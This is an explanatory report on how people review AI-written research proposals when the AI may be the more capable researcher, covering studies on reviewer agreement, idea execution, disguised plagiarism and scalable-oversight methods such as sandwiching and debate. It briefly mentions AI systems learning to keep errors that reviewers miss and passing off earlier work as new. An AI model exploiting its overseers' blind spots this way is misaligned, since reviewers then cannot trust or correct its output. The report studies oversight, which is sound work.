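# Human review of AI-generated research ideas when the AI is the more capable researcher

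## The reviewer's task and the ways a reviewer can be weaker

Human review of AI-generated research ideas means deciding which of the studies an AI system suggests deserve time, money and computing power. A research idea is a question together with a method for answering it. A proposal is the written form of an idea, with a motivation, a method and a plan, and is written before any results exist. The generator is the person or system that produces the ideas, and the reviewer is whoever judges them. Funding agencies have long used reviewers who know roughly as much as the applicants, but an AI generator can know much more than its reviewer. The capability gap is how far a generator exceeds its reviewer in the knowledge or reasoning that a judgement needs. It varies from one judgement to the next. For example, a model may know far more than a biologist about statistics but less about which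 assays fail in practice.

At the companies that build AI systems, those systems already do much of the daily research work, while people make most of the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still involved at least one intervention, and people set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's own figure the same month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates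 AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with people in control and AI serving largely as a research assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. Outsiders can verify little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026),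 Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, though it based this on what it expects from future models.

### One proposal, from prompt to experiment

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between AI-written proposals for AI safety research. They started from 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that could have prompted each one. They also wrote further questions themselves. The model then wrote new proposals in answer to the questions, with a changing selection of paper summaries in its prompt to keep the proposals varied.

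In many systems, software screens AI-generated proposals before anyone reads them. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes pipelines that score candidate ideas for novelty, feasibility and potential impact and use the scores to guide further search. Such screening can be too lenient to make much difference. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound proposals from unsound ones, LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts had rated low. With a more aggressive prompt it caught 55.6%, but it then passed only 74.4% of the good proposals, having previously passed them all.

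In TASTE, four researchers read the three proposals written for one question. Each researcher scored every proposal from one to five on its high-level idea, on its approach and overall, then ranked the three and reported how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their assessments.

The scores for the deception detector combine several decisions. The method's novelty depends on what others have published, and its importance depends on what a working detector would change. It is feasible only if the team can get examples of real deception, which requires someone to say what a model believes and intends. The proposal is sound if a positive result would support the conclusion, which it would not if the detector had only learned to spot nervous phrasing. Whether the work is worth the money depends on what else the same researchers and computers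 could be doing.

TASTE ends once the reviewer has stated a preference. In a laboratory, people or agents then carry out the approved proposal by writing the code, running the experiment and analysing the output, and the reviewer decides whether to continue when the first results arrive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this later part of the reviewer's job to grow. In their sketch of a late stage of automation, agents propose the research directions and even the measures of success, and the human researchers resemble a funding body that evaluates the outputs of a grant.

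### Four kinds of weakness

A reviewer can know less of the literature than the AI, reason less well, have too little time to review so many ideas, or be unable to follow the argument at all. Helping a reviewer with one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

First, a reviewer may know less of the literature than the AI. If the deception detector is an old method under a new name, a reviewer who has never seen the original paper will score it as novel, however skilled she is. She needs to search for earlier work. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) tests a tool that retrieves and ranks related papers and then scores a proposal's method for novelty. On 98 proposals in language processing, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.39 with experts' novelty ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. That is almost exactly the study's adjusted figure for human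 reviewers, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.30 to +0.25, too wide to establish that the tool is as good as a person. The tool's settings were also chosen using the same proposals. Shahhosseini and colleagues add that retrieval by similarity stays close to known clusters of work, so it could easily miss a precedent from a distant field.

A reviewer may have read every relevant paper and still miss that the experiment's control group shares the flaw it was supposed to rule out. Someone pointing out the flaw might help her, but reading more papers will not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave weak AI judges a critic, a stronger model that states whether it agrees with a proposed answer and argues why. In three of five pairings of judge and stronger model, judges told right answers from wrong ones better than when they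 heard only from the answer's author. The other two pairings showed no benefit, and in those the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The test used programming and logic problems with known solutions, and the paper leaves open whether the effect extends to work such as experiment design. A critic may also need to look for mistakes that any researcher would understand at once but few would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

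A reviewer who is able to judge each item may still have too many to read. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of how closely AI proposals match later human research, covers more than 90,000 proposals from six models. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take one person over ten working years. Something similar has already happened with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as the model writes more. A written critique of every item would give the reviewer even more to read. She needs triage, a quick way to choose the few items she will spend time on, and perhaps a random sample of the rejects to see what the triage is missing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that outputs from agents with the same weights and training share errors, so even with triage, a reader who takes the items one at a time can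 miss an assumption that runs through all of them.

There are also arguments that no reviewer could follow, even with unlimited time. Mathematics may offer an example. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. If the account is right, people can accept the proof without understanding it, but they still have to check that the formal statement it proves expresses the conjecture they meant.

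When a full machine check isn't possible, a reviewer can check selected details. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who must decide whether to accept an argument she could not have produced. She asks for one detail at a time and checks it, rejecting the argument if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. For example, a conference schedule may have to satisfy J requirements. If she checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's defence. More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If the model answers adequately and she checks correctly in 95% of rounds, her chance of accepting a true claim after ten rounds is at least 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The right number of checks depends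 on her effort, expertise and fatigue.

### Why a proposal is harder to check than a proof or a program

The method of Zhang and colleagues applies only to statements that are definitely true or false, and "This study is worth running" is hard to put in that form. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues include choosing between research directions among their examples.

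When a task is crisp, a reviewer can check the answer without redoing the work. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The reviewer can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes this test with probability at most 1/2, and passes five independent tests with probability at most 1/32. A reviewer can similarly check a program with a test suite. A proposal has no output to check yet, so the reviewer has to forecast the result. If she rejects the proposal, the experiment usually never happens, and she never learns whether she was wrong.

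Science as a whole has coped with bad forecasts by testing and correcting them over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and special relativity made the idea untenable. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields like psychology. They worry most about research on the safety of advanced AI, where a mistaken conclusion could be tested by the release of a dangerous system.

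The criteria also conflict. Shahhosseini and colleagues say scientific ideas must be both novel and valuable, because novelty without value is arbitrary and value without novelty adds little to what exists. A reviewer who wants more novelty must usually accept less evidence that the method will work, because that evidence would come from earlier studies of the same thing. How she should weigh novelty against evidence depends partly on what the research is for, so reading the proposal more closely won't settle it.

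Good writing also makes review harder. In the *IdeaTaste* study, experts compared AI proposals with human papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. The AI proposals trailed least in presentation, which a reader can see directly, and most in expected success. Training may widen this difference if Bowkis and colleagues are right that a system that learns from human approval will tend to keep the errors human reviewers are least likely to catch.

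### Studying the gap without a superhuman researcher

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger AI system, either to train it or to decide whether to accept its output. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for the task of aligning models smarter than people. In general, no AI researcher more capable than people is available for experiments on research judgement, so investigators create a capability gap using what they have.

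One way is to weaken the reviewer. In "sandwiching", which Elasky and colleagues trace to Cotra in 2021 and to experiments by Bowman and others in 2022, non-experts judge with a model's help, and the investigators compare their verdicts with those of experts. The name reflects the model's ability, which falls between that of the two groups. For research proposals, first-year students could review with an AI adviser while senior researchers supplied the standard. This design keeps a real person as the reviewer, but the standard is limited because an expert's verdict on a proposal is also a forecast.

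Elasky and colleagues replace the human reviewer with a weak model. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers from Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 could solve 28.8% of the logic puzzles by itself, and Opus 4.6 could solve 60.5%. Such experiments are cheap to repeat, and the puzzles have indisputable answers. But a weak model may not make the same mistakes as a tired person. Zhang and colleagues say their simulations, which used models in both roles, do not estimate how reliable a human checker is.

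Later research can also supply the missing knowledge. *IdeaTaste* gives models a 2025 snapshot of the literature and compares their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The later work has to postdate the models' training data, or the models may remember it. The published work shows what researchers chose to do, which is only a loose guide to what would have worked best. Expert reviewers in the study rated AI proposals without a human counterpart lowest, which suggests that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. However, experts who undervalue unfamiliar ideas would have given the same ratings.

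All these designs need a measure of how well a reviewer does, and two are in use. The agreement rate is how often two reviewers prefer the same one of two proposals. Pairwise accuracy is how often a reviewer picks the proposal that is better by some outside standard. Chance is 50% for both. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as its outside standard. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses resemblance to later papers, and also asks experts to compare the proposals. The experts preferred its trained model's proposals in 25 comparisons and those derived from human papers in another 25, with 10 ties.

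Baig and colleagues chose agreement, reasoning that human judgement is the only guide for the tasks that are hardest to verify. They estimate it at 77%, from a simulation in which a different researcher scores each proposal and the higher score wins. Agreement is 83% among pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. Both figures describe clear cases, because they kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence and that rested on a difference of at least two points out of five.

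Estimating reviewers' accuracy from how often they agree requires an assumption about how their errors are related. If two reviewers do better than chance, are each right with probability p, and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. But reviewers who trained in the same field and read the same papers are unlikely to err independently. For example, two reviewers who always prefer the more familiar proposal will agree on every pair, even when the unfamiliar one is better.

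## How well reviewers' scores predict what an idea yields

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so the direct way to test them is to carry out the ideas they have scored. Two linked Stanford studies did this for ideas in natural language processing. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts score proposals by people and by an AI system without knowing which was which. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid other researchers to carry out some of those ideas and had experts score the finished projects. An idea's score before anyone carried it out (its ideation score) gave almost no indication of the finished project's score (its execution score).

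### The 2024 comparison of AI and human proposals

Si and colleagues limited the first study to new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need little computing power and a single researcher can finish one in a few months. They recruited 49 researchers to write one proposal each within ten days, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or computer code. The writers spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300, with a further $1,000 for each of the five best proposals. Thirty-seven of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on. The human ideas in the comparison were therefore fairly typical ideas by good researchers, not their best ones.

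The AI ideas came from a generator built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, it searched an academic database for up to 120 papers, ranked them by relevance, and wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Its prompt included ten of the top papers and a list of the ideas it had already produced. A separate program discarded near-duplicates, which left about 5% of the seeds, or 200 per topic. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the generator ran, so a longer run would mostly have produced repeats.

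Claude expanded the surviving seeds into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament. In each of five rounds, it paired proposals with similar scores and gave a point to the one it judged better. Si and colleagues had tested this method on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after rewriting them as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the study's own ideas, it matched the human reviewers' division into good and bad only 53.3% of the time, barely above chance.

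Reviewers scored three groups of 49 proposals. One group came from the human writers, another contained the generator's top-ranked proposals, and Si picked the third by hand from everything the generator had produced. The two AI groups shared 17 proposals. To hide the source, all proposals followed one template and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and every proposal received two to four reviews.

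On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 for novelty, the generator's top-ranked proposals 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The AI proposals' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The generator's top-ranked proposals did not differ significantly from the human ones in feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13) or overall score (4.85 against 4.68).

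The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73). They barely correlated with scores for feasibility (0.10), which is whether a team could do the work.

Reviewers also agreed little with each other. Si and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores separated them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for the ICLR submissions, but those reviewers were judging finished papers with results.

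### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

For the second study, Si and colleagues signed up 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each chose topics they knew and received an idea on one of them at random, without learning whether a person or the AI had produced it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. On average they spent 103 hours. They completed 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

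The table gives the average scores of the 43 ideas before and after execution, and the correlation between the two scores across the ideas in each group.

| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
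| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but their overall score fell by about 0.6 points. Si and colleagues call the drop from ideation score to execution score the ideation–execution gap. It was significantly larger for AI ideas on all four measures.

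After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea's reviews are averaged into one score. Some become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general, so the test by idea is safer. It supports the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their earlier lead, but it doesn't show whether they ended up worse than the human ideas.

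The correlations matter more to someone choosing between proposals. A correlation of 0.17 means that an AI idea whose expected effectiveness was one standard deviation above average would typically finish only about a sixth of a standard deviation above average. For excitement, the correlation was negative. An accurate average forecast can also hide poor judgement of individual ideas. Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, expecting 4.83 when the finished projects received 4.78, but with a correlation of 0.02 there is no sign that they could tell which human ideas would work better than others.

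These correlations are rough estimates because the samples are small. A correlation has to exceed about 0.40 with 24 AI ideas, or about 0.46 with 19 human ideas, to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the eight does. The samples are also too small to rule out that reviewers have some modest skill. For the AI ideas' effectiveness, for example, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.54.

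Noise in the scores also makes any correlation look weaker than it is. Only a few people scored each proposal, and only one person carried out each idea, so a poor result may reflect the executor rather than the idea. If noise made up half the variation in both sets of scores, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. Reviewers still have to decide from the noisy ideation scores, but this suggests that having more reviewers per proposal would help somewhat.

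### What reviewers had overlooked

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject to see how they changed after execution. Before execution, many reviewers had assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", and then explained that any conference should accept it if the experiments succeeded. After execution, almost every reviewer discussed the results. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" received a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking the model for empathy.

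Nobody could have known that result from the proposal. But reviewers of the finished papers also criticized choices that a proposal normally describes. They objected that one AI project used different metrics from earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computation. Reviewers in the first study had criticized some AI proposals for missing comparisons and unsuitable datasets, so they could spot such problems in a proposal. They seem not to have looked for them consistently, and a checklist might help them do so.

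Reviewers can also give a proposal credit for work that nobody will do. An AI proposal called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included having native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's answers, and one reviewer said this analysis could be a major contribution. The executor replaced the human raters with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. A human writer who expects to run the experiments has a reason to keep the plan feasible, and the human writers in this study scoped their experiments more realistically than the AI did.

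### Other explanations for the fall

Executors changed the human and AI ideas about equally, making an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea. They could change experimental details but not the core method, and Si and colleagues checked every proposed change. Reviewers rated the finished projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas, at 6.48 out of 10 for the human ideas and 6.42 for the AI ones. The clearest difference was that six AI ideas, and no human ones, lost a planned evaluation by people. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the average fall in the AI ideas' scores was slightly larger, so the lost evaluations cannot account for the gap.

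People who worked on AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. Spending less time could have made their results worse, but reviewers gave the code the same average quality score in both groups, and an idea that plainly isn't working may take less time to finish. People who worked on AI ideas also reported knowing their topics slightly better than those who worked on human ideas.

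The overall score fell by 1.98 for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas when reviewers judged finished papers instead of proposals. If reviewers are generally stricter with finished papers, that could explain the human ideas' drop. But it would have lowered the AI ideas' score by about the same amount, so the additional 1.35-point drop must have another cause. Stricter attention to experiments in particular could have lowered the AI ideas' score more, but only if their experiments were weaker, which is part of what the study was meant to measure.

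Chance in the original scores probably explains some of the fall. A group of ideas that happens to receive unusually generous scores will usually score lower with a second set of reviewers, an effect known as regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas that people completed had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, but the generator's 49 top-ranked ideas had averaged only 5.48 in the first study, and the hand-picked ones 5.57. The 19 completed human ideas had averaged 4.83, a little below the 5.10 for all 49. If these differences were pure luck and the full-group averages are the fairer starting point, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3, which reduces the difference between the two falls from 1.8 points to roughly one. On this rough calculation, luck could explain a good part of the gap in effectiveness, but not all of it.

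The effect of drop-out is harder to assess. Of the 23 people who did not finish, one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest gave personal reasons. But people who lose interest in a weak project may also give personal reasons. If executors tended to abandon AI ideas that were going badly, the completed ones make the AI look better than it was, and the true gap is larger than the measured one. If they tended to abandon AI ideas that looked weak on paper, the completed ones would have unusually high ideation scores, and the measured gap would be too large.

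The comparison also covers only one narrow field. Little theory exists to predict whether a new prompt will beat a simple one, so researchers largely have to test it. Reviewers might predict better in a field where theory rules out most bad ideas, and worse on large projects, where more can go wrong between the plan and the result. Si and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to ideas that need complex modelling or large-scale training.

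### Earlier work under new names

Another problem with the novelty scores is that reviewers rated some AI proposals as original when they were not. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' code, and four were AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as randomly chosen examples. The other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the idea to the written paper.

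The experts scored a document 5 when every part of its proposed method matched a part of one or two existing papers, and 4 when a significant portion combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and wrote to the original papers' authors to confirm each case. They confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share is 36% if it includes cases where they could not reach the original authors. Two of the four published examples from the first Stanford study were among the confirmed cases.

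One of those two was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answer. Its steps correspond one to one with those of a method that Lin, Trivedi and Sun had published in *Generating with Confidence* (2023). The proposal's "resonance graph", for example, is the same object as the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the first Stanford study did not notice the overlap and gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, more than a point above the average for AI ideas.

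Those reviewers took some care, linking to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to explain why an idea was not new. Gupta and Pruthi attribute the difference to the instructions, since their own experts were looking for a source from the start. But people who expect plagiarism may see it in an ordinary resemblance. The original authors replied in 18 cases that the experts had rated 4 or 5, and the final score fell below 4 in six of them. The larger weakness is that nobody searched the human-written proposals in the same way. Human researchers also reinvent or borrow methods, so the 24% doesn't measure how much worse AI is.

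Even so, reuse on this scale could account for much of the AI's lead in novelty. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed it in seven of the 36 new proposals, or about a fifth. Suppose that a fifth of the AI proposals in the first study were disguised copies, and that reviewers gave them the average novelty score of 5.64 when they deserved a 2. Correcting those scores would lower the AI average by about 0.7 points, which is most of its 0.8-point lead over the human proposals. If the human proposals contained as many disguised copies, their average would fall too, and much of the lead would survive.

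The execution study offers some indirect support. Although the executors kept the methods the same, the AI ideas' novelty score fell by a full point, while the human ideas' score hardly changed. Reviewers may have found it easier to recognise a familiar method when reading a finished paper.

Automated checks often miss disguised plagiarism. Si and colleagues' generator included a check in which Claude searched for similar papers and compared each with the proposal, but it removed only about 1% of proposals. To measure how much such a check misses, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when given the original, but only 51.3% when it had to find the original itself. The commercial service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar, each tested on 36 of the copies, found none. A clean result from a plagiarism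 check therefore gives a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant literature only weak evidence that an idea is new.

### Newer generators

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the comparison between AI and human ideas is now mostly of historical interest. The evidence about reviewers should stay relevant for longer, because reviewers have changed much less than the systems that write proposals. It could still become outdated if newer systems propose more realistic plans, since less can go wrong with a plan that is affordable and includes the right comparisons.

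Newer AI systems have earned high novelty scores, but the scores don't show that the ideas are original or would yield good results. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) had six experts rate proposals from five AI workflows, some built on newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The two best workflows averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while one that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues suggest that better workflows reduce plagiarism, but they did not search for sources, and a well-disguised copy could earn the same score. They also had no human proposals for comparison and did not carry out any of the ideas.

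Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested whether the text of an idea reveals that someone has made it work. They had an AI model rewrite early versions of 26 research ideas in one attempt each, then paired each untested rewrite with the version that the researchers eventually carried out, with its results removed. An AI judge that saw only the text preferred the researchers' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in ten, and its choice in the other three depended on the order in which it saw them. It favoured the researchers' versions for novelty, by 19 to 3, but leaned towards the rewrites for feasibility, by 16 to 8, even though feasibility is where having done the work ought to show most. The sample is small, the rewrites were longer, and people might judge differently.

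A larger study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), looks at which kinds of ideas AI systems produce, without judging how good they are. The researchers started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave their titles and abstracts to nine AI models, and asked each model for a new idea. After two of the three researchers had checked its labels on 150 papers, one of the nine models, GPT-5.4-mini, classified every idea, including its own, by the gap the idea aimed to fill and by its general approach.

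The AI ideas were far more uniform. Of the human ideas, 12.1% set out to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. Human researchers more often changed something specific, for example by replacing one component of a method or separating two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not bring them closer to the human pattern. When Chen and colleagues let two of the models reason at length before answering, both moved further from it.

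Some of this difference may come from comparing ideas at different stages. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. The human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study had been through this revision and peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts. A researcher may also start by combining two things she has just read about, and find a more specific change only after the combination fails.

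The uniformity is nevertheless a problem, because reviewers can't detect it from ideation scores. The classifying model rated proposals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the nine models, as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but Sonnet's proposals still clustered around the same few kinds of idea. A reviewer may reasonably call one such proposal novel. If she gives the same score to twenty proposals that all connect two literatures, and funds them all, she will get much less variety than she would expect from the scores.

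## Disagreement among reviewers and their treatment of unfamiliar ideas

Every reviewer's score contains some noise, the part that would change with a different reviewer or on a different day. It can also contain bias, an error that most reviewers make in the same direction. A funder can reduce noise by averaging more scores, but this doesn't remove the bias that reviewers share. Scores for research proposals are very noisy. Reviewers also tend to be lenient with proposals outside their expertise and harsh with proposals unlike any earlier work. A more capable AI could produce many proposals of both kinds.

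### Agreement before and after discussion

Baig and colleagues built TASTE, a collection of preferences between AI-written safety proposals, partly to learn how much of the noise they could remove. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and four of them scored each of the 135 proposals. On the five-point scale, a 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 something a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and a 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone, about six minutes each, and then an hour to discuss them with a partner.

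The four researchers who scored a proposal formed two pairs, and the pairs never spoke to each other. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so the agreement rate would not rise if one partner persuaded the other.

The table shows how often researchers in different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals written for the same question. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

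| Researcher's stated confidence | Scoring alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

In TASTE, researchers working alone agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Agreement across all judgements fell slightly after discussion, but it rose for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. The headline improvement from 53% to 68% therefore combines the effect of discussion with the effect of discarding most of the judgements.

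The evidence that discussion helped even the confident judgements is weak. With 65 comparisons, the 95% interval around 68% runs from roughly 57% to 79%, which includes the 59% that confident researchers reached alone. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 preferences counted in the final figure, and their agreement rate on these was 62%, compared with 59% for all of their solo judgements. The largest rise, from 60% to 100%, is based on only seven preferences. However, all seven researchers who still had strong-confidence preferences after discussion did better on them than on their solo judgements as a whole.

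Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging two people's scores would work as well as having them talk. Averaging a confident researcher's solo score with the partner's gave 57% agreement with the other pair, no better than before. The conversation may have worked by helping people judge when to be confident. Strong-confidence judgements beat medium-confidence ones by 10 points before discussion and by 26 points afterwards. A laboratory could act on the verdicts that reviewers still hold firmly after discussion and treat the rest as undecided.

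Structured discussion of this kind has a long history. In the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The IDEA protocol, which the procedure in TASTE resembles, adds a discussion between each expert's first and second answers. When experts estimate a quantity that can later be checked, organisers can learn whether discussion made them more accurate, but with research proposals organisers usually learn only whether it brought the experts' judgements closer together.

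### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Anthropic's model Fable 5 summarise the disagreements, devise categories and sort 129 cases into them. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them did not know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can often resolve these problems, which make up about a third of the total.

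Other disagreements were harder to settle. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different results, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In another 5%, they disagreed about how fully a proposal had to answer the question that prompted it. The rest fit none of the categories.

One pair disagreed about a proposal to test whether jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to break its rules, leave detectable traces in its behaviour. One researcher, who had not seen earlier papers on the subject, ranked it first as a simple and necessary starting point. The other found it obvious and preferred a rival proposal, citing research that suggested jailbroken models sometimes lie. The first researcher then rated the two proposals equally but still slightly preferred the original choice, and the pair agreed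 to disagree.

A more capable AI would probably make several of these problems worse. Its proposals might be harder to read and rely on papers that fewer reviewers know. It might also predict results better than both reviewers, in which case neither reviewer could correct the other. Reviewers would still disagree about what matters most, however capable the AI was, because more knowledge doesn't settle how much a safe but modest result is worth.

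### From noisy scores to a benchmark

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues needed preferences that other people would usually share, so they filtered for strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. Among proposals written for the same question, requiring that gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of preferences from 58 to 18. They therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions, where the same requirement raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

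This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them and another in 36. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. The agreement rate on these was 77%, which serves as the human standard. The rate depends somewhat on which pairs were dropped. When Baig and colleagues made part of the selection at random, it ranged from 70% to 82%.

Nineteen AI models then predicted which proposal the researcher had preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the lowest, at 41%. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. If nineteen models guessed independently, there would be nearly a 40% chance that at least one scored above that range. Fable 5's score is a little more convincing because it rose with the amount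 of reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting. The rise was similar, from 46% to 58%, when the model scored each proposal separately.

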